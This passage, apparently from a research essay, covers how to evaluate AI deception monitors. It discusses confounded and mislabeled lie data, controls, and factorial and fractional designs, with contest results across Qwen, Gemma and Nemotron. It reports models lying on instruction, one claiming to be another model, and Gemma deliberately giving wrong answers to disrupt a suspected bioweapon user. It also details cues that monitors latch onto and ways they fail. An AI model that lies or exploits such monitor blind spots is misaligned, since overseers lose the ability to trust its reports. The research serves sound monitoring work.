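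The likely explanation is that language models learn from similar text and so tend to know the same things. When one of the two models did not know an answer, the other failed about 96% of the time, compared with a base rate of roughly 23%. The judge could therefore use its own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. EleutherAI also checked simpler explanations. Features of the reply predicted no better than chance, a predictor based on the question alone made predictions in the wrong direction, and judges were at chance when the denial concerned the model itself instead of an outside fact. With only 120 conversations, these checks could have missed a smaller effect, and the difference between 0.66 and 0.76 may be noise.

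This kind of inference can be reasonable. A model that says it doesn't know the capital of France is probably lying, and a monitor ought to flag it. But the inference makes a change in score harder to explain. If the judge does worse on a new model family, the reason may be that the new family knows different things, for example because its developer removed some subjects from its training data. The judge would then flag the model for hiding knowledge it never had.

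### Labels that are wrong more often in some cells

In the cases so far, the labels were correct but were also tied to other factors, such as the model or the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives reasons to doubt many of the labels themselves, and these reasons apply more strongly to some models and prompts than to others.

Testers often label a statement as a lie when it contradicts what the model says in a neutral setting. This assumes that the new prompt doesn't change the model's beliefs. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest. With role-playing prompts from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to stop, but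 the same labeling rule would count both its role-played statements and its claim to be Qwen as lies.

The MASK replies are also doubtful because they can look like fiction writing rather than attempts to fool anyone. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who assures the President that no documents are missing, and it surrounds the dialogue with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression. Larger and newer models generally found these scenarios less plausible than smaller ones did, so the same prompt may produce something closer to deception in one model and closer to fiction in another.

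A user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help make a bioweapon, and requested a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A rule based only on the letter counts this response as a lie, even though Gemma told the user what it was doing. Another model might give the same letter without explaining why. The researchers warn that an evaluation that works for one model may not work for another.

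Labeling errors can look like a failure to generalize. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of real lies and flags 5% of everything else. In one cell, all 100 replies labeled as lies really are lies, and measured recall is 90%. In another, 40 of the 100 are role-play or changed beliefs. The monitor flags 54 of the 60 real lies and 2 of the other 40, so measured recall is 56%. Measured recall is 34 points lower even though the monitor has not changed, and the tester may blame the new model or prompt.

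Training models to lie doesn't guarantee better labels. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may just be carrying out a learned response, and Cooney and colleagues showed that many existing model organisms do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Taking labels from the chain of thought gives clear positives when a model writes down its intention to deceive, but it marks any other deception as benign. A monitor that detects only written intentions would score perfectly on such data, and comparisons between models would partly reflect how much each one writes.

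### Controls and what they leave open

The most direct control for model identity is to take examples of both labels from the same model, which Lin and colleagues recommend for all future detection work. A fine-tuned model and its original should count as two models, as the perfect but uninformative Qwen direction shows. However, same-model pairs don't control for the prompt. For example, all of the lies and honest answers behind *Rift*'s perfect scores across subjects came from one Qwen model.

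A tester can also put both answers under the same prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did by inserting the default assistant's true answer after a persona prompt. On Llama, the AUROC of a probe that reads the model's response to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of a probe trained on pairs of true and false replies to identical prompts barely changed (0.906 to 0.901), which suggests that controlling the prompt during training helps. But the model would be unlikely to produce the inserted true answer in that role, and the answer goes against the persona instruction. A probe that scores below chance may therefore be tracking how likely the text is, or whether it follows the instruction, instead of the prompt.

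An honest-versus-honest baseline applies the monitor to honest transcripts from two sources. If the monitor's scores separate them, it is responding to the source. The tester should use the monitor as trained, because a new classifier trained on the sources would show only that they can be told apart, not that the monitor does so. A result near 0.5 (chance) suggests that the monitor isn't responding to the source in honest transcripts, but it doesn't show that the monitor detects deception. The baseline also can't reveal a cue that appears only when a model lies, such as a characteristic style of lying.

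A source-only classifier predicts the label from the name of the model, prompt template or dataset. In the invented example it scores 90%, so a monitor's score of 90% on the same data is not evidence that it can detect lies. A monitor that beats this baseline is using additional information, but that information may not concern honesty. The classifier can also use only the sources that the tester thought to record. EleutherAI's test, which used the question without the reply, applies the same idea to a cue that no dataset label would have captured.

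Matching correctness means comparing lies with honest mistakes, so that a monitor can't succeed by spotting wrong answers. But models make honest mistakes on hard questions and tell lies on questions they could have answered, so the monitor may respond to difficulty instead. *Rift* keeps the questions and wrong answers the same by using two GPT-2 models. One answers correctly unless a trigger word appears, and the other has learned only the wrong answers. *Rift* measures how much of the activation pattern lies outside its eight strongest directions. For the smaller version of GPT-2, this was 0.165 when the first model lied and 0.077 when the second made an honest mistake.

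This rules out incorrect answers as the explanation, but it ties the label to the model and the trigger. Model identity doesn't seem to matter much, because the first model scored 0.076 when it answered honestly. The trigger is harder to rule out because it appeared only in the prompts that produced lies. It would be useful to also test a model trained to answer correctly even when the trigger is present.

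Matching prompt lengths prevents a monitor from treating long prompts as a sign of deception, but not from using other differences in format or wording. Padding prompts to match their lengths can also disturb the model's activations. When *Rift* added filler to honest prompts, the AUROC of a probe transferred from Qwen to a Phi-3 model fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler had altered Phi-3's activations far more than those of the other models, so the paper does not establish whether the matched length or the filler itself caused the drop. Selecting prompts that already have similar lengths avoids padding but leaves a smaller and perhaps less typical sample.

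Even several controls together can miss a cue. Von Klinski and colleagues built separate tests for likelihood, obedience to instructions and the persona's beliefs, and on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly. But when both answers were given under the same persona prompt, it scored 0.171. They conclude that other, unidentified confounding factors probably exist.

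## Testing every combination: main effects and interactions

A full factorial design includes every combination of the factors' levels. Two levels each of model family, prompt source, task domain and persona give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. If every cell contains both misbehaving and benign examples, the tester can work out how much each factor changes the monitor's score and how much that change depends on the other factors.

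The method comes from agricultural research. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, argued against the maxim that a researcher should ask Nature one question at a time. Fisher wrote that Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, notes that Fisher could not yet point to any successful experiment designed this way, but by 1935 many national agricultural research organizations were using the approach.

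Yates (1935) used an imaginary dispute in *Complex Experiments* to argue for testing factors in combination. One researcher tests fertilizers on a single variety of a new crop, while another compares varieties at a single level of fertilizer. When the variety trials produce a better plant, nobody knows whether it responds to fertilizer as the old variety did. The variety trials have a similar problem, because they used a fertilizer level that nobody now recommends. Similarly, if one team tests a probe on several model families with trivia prompts, and another tests it with several prompt sources on Llama, a developer still doesn't know how the probe will do on Qwen with finance prompts.

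### Calculating the effects

Yates worked through a trial on peas with two fertilizers, nitrogen and potash. In the table, −1 means a fertilizer is absent and +1 means it is present. The interaction column is the product of the two codes, and each yield is a total over six repetitions.

| Treatment | Nitrogen | Potash | Interaction | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1 | +1 | 317.3 |
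| Nitrogen only | +1 | −1 | −1 | 365.1 |
| Potash only | −1 | +1 | −1 | 307.5 |
| Both | +1 | +1 | +1 | 327.1 |

The main effect of nitrogen is the average yield with it minus the average yield without it, or 346.1 − 312.4 = 33.7. Nitrogen added 47.8 without potash and 19.6 with it, and the main effect is the average of the two. The same calculation gives potash a main effect of −23.9.

One formula covers every effect. With *k* factors at two levels each,

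effect = (sum of *s* × *y* over all cells) / 2^(*k*−1),

where *y* is a cell's score and *s* is the cell's code in the column for that effect. For the interaction in the pea trial this gives (317.3 − 365.1 − 307.5 + 327.1) / 2 = −14.1.

The formula is equivalent to fitting the model

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*_N *x*_N + *b*_K *x*_K + *b*_NK *x*_N *x*_K + error,

where *x*_N and *x*_K are the codes for nitrogen and potash. Each effect is twice the matching coefficient, because going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. With four factors the model has 16 coefficients: the average, four main effects, six interactions between two factors, four between three, and one among all four.

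The formula defines an interaction as half the difference between two effects, here half of 19.6 − 47.8. According to VSNi's *The rule of three*, Yates added the half after the statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that factorial experiments measure interactions imprecisely. Halving an estimate also halves its standard error, so it doesn't answer Neyman's objection. In the invented example, the interaction of 0.25 between the broker persona and the finance prompts was the full difference, without the halving. An interaction calculated this way has twice the standard error of a main effect, so a tester needs four times as many transcripts to measure it as precisely.

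### Changing one factor at a time

A tester could instead choose a baseline cell and change each factor separately, returning to the baseline each time. With four factors this takes only five cells.

The plan can miss the cause of a failure. If the joint explanation in the invented example is true, the separate losses from Qwen, the finance prompts and the broker persona add up to 0.10, so a tester would expect a score of 0.85 when all three factors change. The actual score is 0.60, because most of the loss comes from combining the broker with finance questions, a pairing the plan never tests. The pea trial shows a milder version of this problem. Adding the separate effects of nitrogen and potash to the untreated yield predicts 355.3, but the plots with both fertilizers yielded 327.1.

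Changing one factor at a time is also less precise. Suppose that the score in each cell has variance σ² and that errors in different cells are independent. In the five-cell plan, each effect is the difference between two cells, so its variance is

σ² + σ² = 2σ².

In the 16-cell factorial, each main effect is the average of eight cells minus the average of the other eight, so its variance is

σ²/8 + σ²/8 = σ²/4.

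The gain comes from using every cell in all four comparisons. Yates pointed out that with two factors each plot is "used twice over".

The eightfold difference overstates the advantage, because the factorial also has more than three times as many cells. If the tester spreads the transcripts for 16 cells evenly over the five-cell plan, each cell has 3.2 times as many, and the variance of each effect falls to 2σ²/3.2 = 0.625σ². The best split gives the baseline twice as many transcripts as each other cell, which lowers the variance to about 0.56σ², still 2.25 times the variance in the factorial. This comparison leaves out the work of building prompts, and 16 kinds may be much harder to build than five.

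The factorial design's precision applies to average effects. If the factors interact strongly, a developer may care less about the average effect of switching to Qwen than about the effect of that switch with finance prompts and the broker persona. That effect is a difference between two cells, so its variance is again 2σ². Yates accepted this loss of precision, arguing that an experimenter who discovers an interaction has at least avoided a false conclusion.

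Some researchers have assumed that interactions are negligible. Yates describes cotton-spinning experiments in which the statistician Tippett studied three or four factors at once on that assumption, but Yates considered it unsatisfactory in biology. Results from a lie-detection contest suggest that the assumption can be roughly right for one monitor and badly wrong for another.

### Three model families and two datasets

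EleutherAI entered the contest described in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the organizers' page. According to that page, the contest ran from June 29 to July 26, 2026, and nine independent teams made its datasets. During the contest, entrants tested their detectors on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, each of which covered the same three model families. EleutherAI published the AUROC of every baseline for all six combinations of dataset and model family.

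The table shows two of the baselines, a probe and a judge. The mean probe is presumably the Liars' Bench probe of the same name, which is trained on the same statements produced under honest and deceptive instructions.

| Monitor and dataset | Nemotron | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe, Iris | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 |
| Mean probe, Notus | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Change | +0.073 | −0.333 | −0.348 |
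| Judge, Iris | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 |
| Judge, Notus | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
| Change | −0.359 | −0.438 | −0.419 |

The main effect of the dataset is the average of the three families' changes. For the judge this is −0.405, which is fairly close to the change in each family. For the mean probe it is −0.203, but Qwen and Gemma lose far more than that and Nemotron gains slightly.

A single pair of +1 and −1 codes can't represent three families, so the calculation uses averages. If family and dataset didn't interact, each score would equal the overall average plus one adjustment for its family and another for its dataset. For the mean probe on Nemotron and Iris, this gives 0.613, but the actual score is 0.475. Summing the squares of the family adjustments, the dataset adjustments and these differences separately shows how much of the variation each source accounts for. In the mean probe's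 six scores, family accounts for 38% of the variation, dataset for 32% and their interaction for 30%. In the judge's scores, dataset accounts for 98%, and family and the interaction for about 1% each.

Two other baseline probes behaved even less consistently. One, labeled "dyl", fell from 0.854 to 0.495 on Qwen and rose from 0.338 to 0.705 on Gemma when the dataset changed, while Nemotron barely moved. The two large changes nearly cancel, so the main effect of the dataset is only +0.008. The other, the follow-up probe, did far better on Qwen than on the other two families on Iris, so a tester who had only that dataset would have concluded that this kind of probe suits Qwen. On Notus, however, Qwen had the lowest score of the three, at 0.480.

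On Nemotron, the mean probe was already at chance on Iris, so it had no signal to lose, and its small gain doesn't mean that it is robust on that family. The judge's scores fell by similar amounts on all three families, which may partly reflect the limits of the scale, because they started near the top and ended not far above chance. In both cases the interaction depends on the starting scores as well as on the effect of the new data.

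The results also depend on the choice of measure. On the mean probe, AUROC falls by almost the same amount for Qwen and Gemma, but balanced accuracy falls by 0.128 for Qwen and 0.060 for Gemma. The dyl probe's reversal disappears in balanced accuracy, where all six of its scores lie between 0.487 and 0.515. Its threshold was probably so badly placed that it put nearly every transcript in the same class.

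The monitor can also be a factor. EleutherAI's final text-based detector lost between 0.053 and 0.097 when the data changed from Iris to Notus, compared with 0.359 to 0.438 for the baseline judge. Notus is therefore harder for some text monitors than for others. The rules allowed only one separate judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, so the improvement came from how EleutherAI used it. The detector first had the judge answer the question without seeing the reply, and then break the reply into separate claims. EleutherAI's figures are somewhat optimistic because the team refined its detector through repeated submissions scored on the same two datasets.

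The contest's final test used ten held-out datasets, each from a single model, rather than every combination of model and lie. *The Geometry of Lies* tested a probe on eight of them, and the probe's scores ranged from 0.505 to 0.895. Without the missing combinations, we can't separate the effect of the model from that of the lie.

### Dividing one fall between two changes

Suppose a tester had run the mean probe only on Qwen with Iris, where it scored 0.950, and on Nemotron with Notus, where it scored 0.548. The tester wants to know how much of the 0.402 drop came from the new model family and how much from the new dataset.

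With the other two cells available, an obvious method is to change one factor and then the other. The answer depends on the order.

| Order | Due to family | Due to dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Family, then dataset | −0.475 | +0.073 |
| Dataset, then family | −0.069 | −0.333 |
| Average | −0.272 | −0.130 |

If the family changes first, it accounts for more than the whole fall, and the new dataset seems to help a little. If the dataset changes first, it accounts for most of the fall. Both calculations are correct. Either change alone removes most of the probe's signal, so most of the fall is attributed to whichever comes first. The two separate losses add up to 0.808, which would leave a score of 0.142. The actual score is 0.406 higher, and this difference is the interaction.

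If Gemma replaced Nemotron, the order of the two changes would hardly matter, because the mean probe loses nearly the same amount on Qwen and Gemma when the dataset changes. The family would account for −0.138 and the dataset for −0.348 in one order, and for −0.153 and −0.333 in the other.

Averaging over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's performance among several shifts in its data. *ShapShift* (2026) applies them to changes in a model's predictions and describes a growing number of such methods. One of these divides the change among groups of features or inputs that a person can choose by hand, much as a tester chooses factors.

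Shapley values always add up to the total change, and a factor that never affects the score gets zero. With two factors at two levels, they are the same as the main effects. In Yates's figures for the pea trial, for example, the main effects of nitrogen and potash, 33.7 and −23.9, add up to 9.8, the difference between plots with both fertilizers and plots with neither. With three factors, the main effects add up to the total change only if there is no interaction among all three.

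But the averaging divides an interaction equally between the factors by convention, since nothing in the data favors an equal split over any other. From the starting cell, changing only the family lowers performance by 0.475, and changing only the dataset lowers it by 0.333. The Shapley value adds half of the 0.406 overlap back to each, which gives −0.272 for family and −0.130 for dataset.

The averages can therefore mislead a developer who wants to repair the monitor. Given the value of −0.272 for family, the developer might expect going back to Qwen to recover 0.272. If the data stay the same, it recovers only 0.069, raising the score from 0.548 to 0.617. Going back to Iris while keeping Nemotron lowers the score by 0.073, although the developer might expect a gain of 0.130 from the Shapley value. To recover the original performance, the developer would have to deal with both problems,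 which the four separate scores show more clearly than the two averages.

In the invented example, the joint explanation gives Shapley values of −0.175 for the persona, −0.155 for the finance prompts and −0.02 for Qwen. A monitor with three separate weaknesses of those sizes and no interaction would have the same values. Retraining that monitor on the broker persona with trivia prompts could recover as much as 0.175. If the joint explanation is true, the same retraining could recover only the 0.05 that the monitor loses when the persona appears with trivia prompts.

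The values also depend on how the tester defines the factors. For example, the finance prompts could count as two factors, format and topic. If the interaction of 0.25 appeared only when the format, the topic and the persona all changed together, each factor would receive a third of it. The persona's share of the fall would drop from 0.175 to 0.133, although no score had changed.

Calculating Shapley values requires a score for every combination, which means eight cells for three factors and 16 for four. A tester who has only the first and last cells would have to estimate the missing scores, and those estimates would depend on assumptions about the interactions. If any cells are missing, some effects can't be estimated separately from each other.

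### Noise and bundled factors in the contest data

The contest grid has six scores, and the model with all its interactions has six coefficients, so it fits perfectly and leaves nothing over from which to judge the noise. An estimate of the noise has to come from inside the cells. For a monitor at chance, the standard error of AUROC is approximately

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of lies and honest replies. EleutherAI gives 400 transcripts per dataset, and the published balanced accuracies fit an even split in each cell. With 200 of each, the standard error is 0.029. In *The Geometry of Lies*, a detector scored 0.604 on a held-out contest dataset of this size, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.66, which implies almost the same standard error.

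A change between two cells near chance has a standard error of about 0.041, so Nemotron's gain of 0.073 could easily be noise. The interaction of 0.406 is too large to be noise, because its standard error is at most 0.058. The judge's performance fell by 0.079 more on Qwen than on Nemotron, which is just under two standard errors, so its results are compatible with no interaction or with one large enough to matter. These calculations cover only chance variation among transcripts. Results could also differ on another dataset built like Notus or another model from the same family.

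The Iris and Notus datasets differ in more than one of the four factors. The judge's fall of 0.405 from Iris to Notus is therefore well measured, but it can't be attributed to prompt source, task domain or persona alone. EleutherAI, which never saw the contents of either dataset, suspected that Notus was harder because it contained several difficult kinds of scenario.

Model family also combines several factors. The Qwen and Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while the Nemotron model has about 120 billion. The permitted judge model came from the same family as one of the three monitored models. The organizers corrected the contest's starter code on July 22, and *The Geometry of Lies* leaves it unclear whether the official activation readings for the Qwen liars came from the fine-tuned models or from the original.

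The development data, which the organizers gave entrants for building their detectors, show how one style of lying can be concentrated in one model family. EleutherAI lists examples from 23 of these datasets, of which 19 came from Qwen models, three from Gemma and one from Nemotron. Most of the lies are short factual errors, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 2. The only theatrical ones, including a claim that Somalia is a delicious type of pasta, came from two fine-tuned Gemma models. If the validation data had the same pattern, some of the apparent effect of Gemma would come from theatrical lying. Probes fitted separately to each family would also have had far more varied training data for Qwen than for Nemotron, which might explain why some probes worked well on one and not at all on the other.

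Yates described a similar weakness in a barley experiment that began in 1852. The experiment combined every mineral fertilizer with every nitrogen treatment, but each nitrogen treatment occupied its own strip of the field. If the soil grew richer from one side to the other, this would have looked like an effect of nitrogen. Modern field trials avoid this problem by assigning treatments to plots at random. A tester can't change which model family wrote an existing transcript, but can randomly assign questions and styles of lying within every family. In this contest, that would have meant collecting theatrical lies from Qwen and Nemotron as well as from Gemma.

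## Testing a fraction of the combinations, and which effects then merge

The number of combinations to test, or cells, grows quickly as factors and levels are added. Four factors at two levels each give 16 cells, a fifth two-level factor doubles that to 32, and four factors at three levels give 81. A fractional factorial design tests only some of the cells, chosen to keep the factor levels balanced. As a result, some effects share a single estimate. These effects are called aliases of one another, and collecting more transcripts from the same cells can't separate them.

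The British statistician D. J. Finney introduced these designs in 1945, according to *Orthogonal Arrays* by Lin and Stufken (2025). They were meant to save land and material in field trials. The drawback, already stated in *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946), is that nobody can tell which of several aliases produced an observed difference in yields.

### Two cells with everything changed

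The most extreme fraction has only two cells, one with familiar data and one in which the model family (A), prompt source (B), task domain (C) and persona (D) are all new. Code each familiar level as −1 and each new level as +1. The full model is

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*_A *x*_A + … + *b*_AB *x*_A *x*_B + … + *b*_ABCD *x*_A *x*_B *x*_C *x*_D.

In the familiar cell every *x* is −1. A product of two or four of them is therefore +1, while a single *x* or a product of three is −1. In the new cell every product is +1. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the average, the six two-factor terms and the four-factor term, and doubles the other eight coefficients. Since an effect is twice its coefficient,

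new score − familiar score = A + B + C + D + ABC + ABD + ACD + BCD.

The change in score estimates the sum of four main effects and four three-factor interactions. A fall of 0.35 could come from any of them, and a score that barely changes could result from a large loss and a large gain cancelling out.

The formula has no terms for two-factor interactions, but the main effects include part of each one. In the invented example, an extra 0.25 is lost when the broker persona is used with finance prompts. Half of that loss is included in the main effect of persona and half in the main effect of the prompts.

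### Half of the 16 cells

A tester can choose eight of the 16 cells by listing all eight combinations of A, B and C, then multiplying the three codes in each to set the persona (D = ABC). In the table below, the prompts either instruct the model to lie or pressure it to lie. Each cell also needs honest transcripts from matching prompts.

| A | B | C | D = ABC | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Llama, instructed, trivia, default |
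| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Qwen, instructed, trivia, broker |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Llama, pressured, trivia, broker |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Qwen, pressured, trivia, default |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | Llama, instructed, finance, broker |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Qwen, instructed, finance, default |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Llama, pressured, finance, default |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Qwen, pressured, finance, broker |

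Any three of the four factors form a full factorial here, with each of their eight combinations appearing once. If one factor turns out not to matter at all, the tester can still separate all the effects of the other three after running only half the cells.

To find the aliases, note that any column multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, which statisticians write as I. Multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D gives

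I = ABCD,

the defining relation of the design. Multiplying this by any effect gives its alias. For family, A × ABCD = A²BCD = BCD, because A² = I. For the interaction of family and prompt source, AB × ABCD = CD.

| Reported effect | What the eight cells measure |
|---|---|
| Family | A + BCD |
| Prompt source | B + ACD |
| Domain | C + ABD |
| Persona | D + ABC |
| Family × prompt source, or domain × persona | AB + CD |
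| Family × domain, or prompt source × persona | AC + BD |
| Family × persona, or prompt source × domain | AD + BC |

The AB column is +1 for Llama with instructed lies and for Qwen with pressured lies. The CD column is +1 for the default persona on trivia and for the broker on finance. In the half fraction these are the same four cells, so both interaction estimates compare those four with the other four. If the estimate is large and negative, the probe may do especially badly on Qwen under pressure, or it may mistake a broker's talk about finance for lying. The eight scores fit both explanations equally well, but a developer would respond to the first problem with pressured transcripts from Qwen and to the second with honest sales talk.

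This is why *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* judged fractions to be of little use with fewer than five factors. Fractions are less likely to distort the main effects. In a worked example from *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961), the half fraction gives main effects of 5.4, −0.4, 7.6 and 0.8, while all 16 cells give 5.6, −0.3, 7.7 and 0.9. The estimates are close because the three-factor interactions are small.

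### Resolution, and a fifth factor

Box and Hunter graded fractions by resolution, which for two-level designs of this kind is the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation.

| Resolution | Main effects | Two-factor interactions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Separate from one another, but merge with two-factor interactions | Merge with main effects and sometimes with one another | Three factors in four cells, I = ABC |
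| IV | Separate from one another and from two-factor interactions | Merge with one another | Four factors in eight cells, I = ABCD |
| V | Separate from one another and from two-factor interactions | Separate from one another, but merge with three-factor interactions | Five factors in 16 cells, I = ABCDE |

Adding a fifth factor can therefore make a half fraction much more informative. For probes, a natural fifth factor, E, is whether the monitored model wrote the text it is processing. The tester codes on-policy text as +1 and off-policy text as −1, and sets E = ABCD. The tester then runs all 16 combinations of the original four factors, using on-policy text when an even number of them are at their new level and off-policy text otherwise.

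The family × prompt source interaction now merges only with the three-factor interaction CDE, and the main effect of family only with BCDE. A full factorial in four factors also takes 16 cells, and it separately estimates the four three-factor interactions and the four-factor interaction. The five-factor design instead uses those five estimates for the effect of on-policy text and its interactions with the other four factors.

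Which model writes the off-policy text affects which effects merge. If Qwen writes it for Llama and Llama writes it for Qwen, the product AE is −1 whenever Llama is the writer and +1 whenever Qwen is. The interaction between family and on-policy text is then the same as the main effect of the writer, and its alias is BCD. A third model, such as Gemma, could write all the off-policy text instead. Llama and Qwen would then process the same off-policy text, but the main effect of on-policy text would include any difference between Gemma's writing and theirs.

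### A real interaction reported as a main effect

A tester with less money might run three factors in four cells. In the invented example, setting family equal to the product of prompts and persona gives a resolution III design. If the joint explanation is true, and most of the loss comes from the broker answering finance questions, the scores are as follows.

| Cell | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen, trivia, default | 0.93 |
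| Llama, finance, default | 0.92 |
| Llama, trivia, broker | 0.90 |
| Qwen, finance, broker | 0.60 |

Qwen averages 0.765 and Llama 0.910, so the tester reports that changing the model family causes a drop of 0.145. The true drop is 0.02, and the other 0.125 is half of the 0.25 interaction between persona and prompts. That interaction affects only one cell, which happens to use Qwen.

Testing only the remaining four cells would make the new model family appear to help. In these cells, Llama scores 0.95 with trivia and the default persona and 0.62 with finance and the broker, while Qwen scores 0.90 with finance and the default persona and 0.88 with trivia and the broker. Qwen averages 0.890 against Llama's 0.785, a difference of 0.105. Averaging this estimate with the one from the first four cells recovers the true effect of −0.02, but that requires testing all eight cells.

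Box and Hunter give a similar example, in which engineers at a chemical plant tested seven possible causes of slow filtration in eight runs. Adding caustic soda more slowly seemed to shorten filtration by 22.8 minutes, raising the temperature by 16.6 minutes, and using well water by 10.9 minutes. The simplest interpretation was that these were three main effects. The engineers then did eight more runs with every setting reversed, which separated the main effects from the two-factor interactions. The main effect of temperature was only 0.4 minutes, and the other 16.2 minutes came from a group of three interactions.

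The most likely of these interactions was between the water source and the rate of adding caustic soda. Well water lengthened the average filtration time from 68.5 to 78.0 minutes when the caustic soda was added quickly, but shortened it from 65.4 to 42.6 minutes when it was added slowly. The engineers confirmed this by changing only the water and the rate of addition, which cut filtration to around 40 minutes without raising the temperature.

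### Factors with three levels

Two levels per factor are often too few, since a result for Llama and Qwen may not hold for Gemma. Lin and Stufken give a nine-row orthogonal array for four factors at three levels each, which replaces the 81 possible combinations. In an orthogonal array of this type, every pair of columns contains every combination of levels equally often, here once. The labels below are illustrative, and "spontaneous" means that the prompt neither asks for a lie nor applies pressure.

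| Family | Prompt source | Domain | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Instructed | Trivia | Default |
| Llama | Pressured | Finance | Doctor |
| Llama | Spontaneous | Coding | Broker |
| Qwen | Instructed | Finance | Broker |
| Qwen | Pressured | Coding | Default |
| Qwen | Spontaneous | Trivia | Doctor |
| Gemma | Instructed | Coding | Doctor |
| Gemma | Pressured | Trivia | Broker |
| Gemma | Spontaneous | Finance | Default |

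Each family is paired with each prompt source, domain and persona once, so comparing family averages is fair if the factors do not interact. The nine scores give nine degrees of freedom. The overall average uses one, and the four factors use the other eight, because each has three levels and needs two independent comparisons. None remain for estimating interactions or error. *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (Xu, Phoa and Wong, 2008) calls such a design saturated, because *N* − 1 = *m*(*s* − 1) for *N* cells and *m* factors with *s* levels each.

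The broker answers finance questions in only one of these cells, with Qwen and instructed lies. If that cell's score drops by 0.25 and nothing else affects the scores, Qwen's average falls by 0.083 and so does the average for instructed lies. The tester would wrongly report one weakness on Qwen and another on instructed lies. The main-effects model fits all nine scores perfectly, so there is no leftover error that could reveal the mistake. Resampling transcripts within each cell would measure the noise in each score but would not detect this mistake.

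Estimating every main effect and two-factor interaction among four three-level factors takes at least 33 cells: 1 for the overall mean, 8 for the main effects and 24 for the interactions (six pairs of factors, four comparisons each). The size of a regular fraction, one defined by relations such as D = ABC, must be a power of three, so 27 cells are too few and the next size is the full 81. If only model family needs three levels, a 12-cell array listed by Lin and Stufken can accommodate it and four two-level factors. After the main effects are estimated, five degrees of freedom remain, which is too few for all the interactions.

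### Many factors in few cells

Robin Plackett and Peter Burman developed another family of small designs in Britain during the Second World War, when engineers working on an anti-aircraft fuse had to study many variables at once (Box and Bisgaard, 1992, *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?*). They published the designs in 1946. The number of cells in each design is a multiple of four, and the best-known one handles 11 two-level factors in 12 cells. A tester could use it to split prompt source into factors such as format, length, number of turns and way of eliciting the lie.

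If only three of the 11 factors matter, the 12 cells cover all eight combinations of those three, four of them twice. Box and Bisgaard point out that this holds for all 165 ways of choosing three factors. They illustrate the design with data on defects in car instrument panels, where three of ten possible causes stood out.

The weakness is partial aliasing, in which the estimate of a main effect includes a fraction of many two-factor interactions. Xu and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment that used the 12-run design to test how seven factors, A to G, affected the fatigue life of repaired castings. The original analysis found a clear effect of F and a weaker effect of D (a coefficient of −0.258), but the sign of D's effect contradicted earlier work. Ten years later, Michael Hamada and Jeff Wu showed that a model with F and the interaction FG explained 89% of the variation, compared with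 59% for a model with F and D.

The raw data show that the effect of F depended on G. When G was low, F raised the average logged lifetime from 4.72 to 6.56, but when G was high, the average was 5.82 at both levels of F. The column for D matches the product of F and G in eight runs and differs in four, so the estimate for D includes (8 − 4)/12, or one third, of the FG coefficient. Since that coefficient was −0.459, it accounts for about −0.153 of the −0.258 estimated for D. The rest may be noise or another interaction.

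According to Xu and colleagues, Hamada and Wu warned that an analyst who ignores interactions can miss important effects, report false ones, or get the sign of an effect wrong and recommend the wrong setting. The invented example produced the last two errors, because the small true loss on Qwen appeared as a large loss in one half of the cells and as a gain in the other.

Two-level designs have begun to appear in research on prompts. *TCARD* (2026) screens prompt components for a language model but limits how many each prompt contains, because too many instructions at once tend to confuse the model. A Plackett–Burman design would put each component in half of the prompts, and some prompts would contain most of the components. The limit in *TCARD* makes its design only nearly balanced. Anyone testing monitors with layered personas, formats and instructions may face the same problem.

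### Are high-order interactions small?

All these designs test fewer combinations by assuming that some interactions are negligible. Statisticians usually defend this assumption with three empirical principles. Sparsity means that only a few effects matter much. Hierarchy means that interactions tend to be smaller than main effects. Heredity means that an interaction seldom matters unless at least one of its factors also has a main effect.

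Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, measured such regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. *A Graphical Comparison of Screening Designs using Support Recovery Probabilities* (2023) cites work of this kind to support the view that few interactions are active and that those few are typically smaller than the active main effects. But Li's study is a mechanical engineering dissertation, and its findings may not hold for language-model monitors.

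Box and Hunter's reasons for expecting high-order interactions to be small apply poorly to monitors. They expected the response to change smoothly with continuous variables such as temperature, and they expected some similarity in how the different versions of a qualitative variable behave. Model family and persona are qualitative, and a probe can work well on one family and not at all on another. Even for industrial experiments, Box and Hunter thought it too strong to say that an experimenter assumes certain effects are negligible. They preferred to treat the idea as a tentative supposition and check it as results came in.

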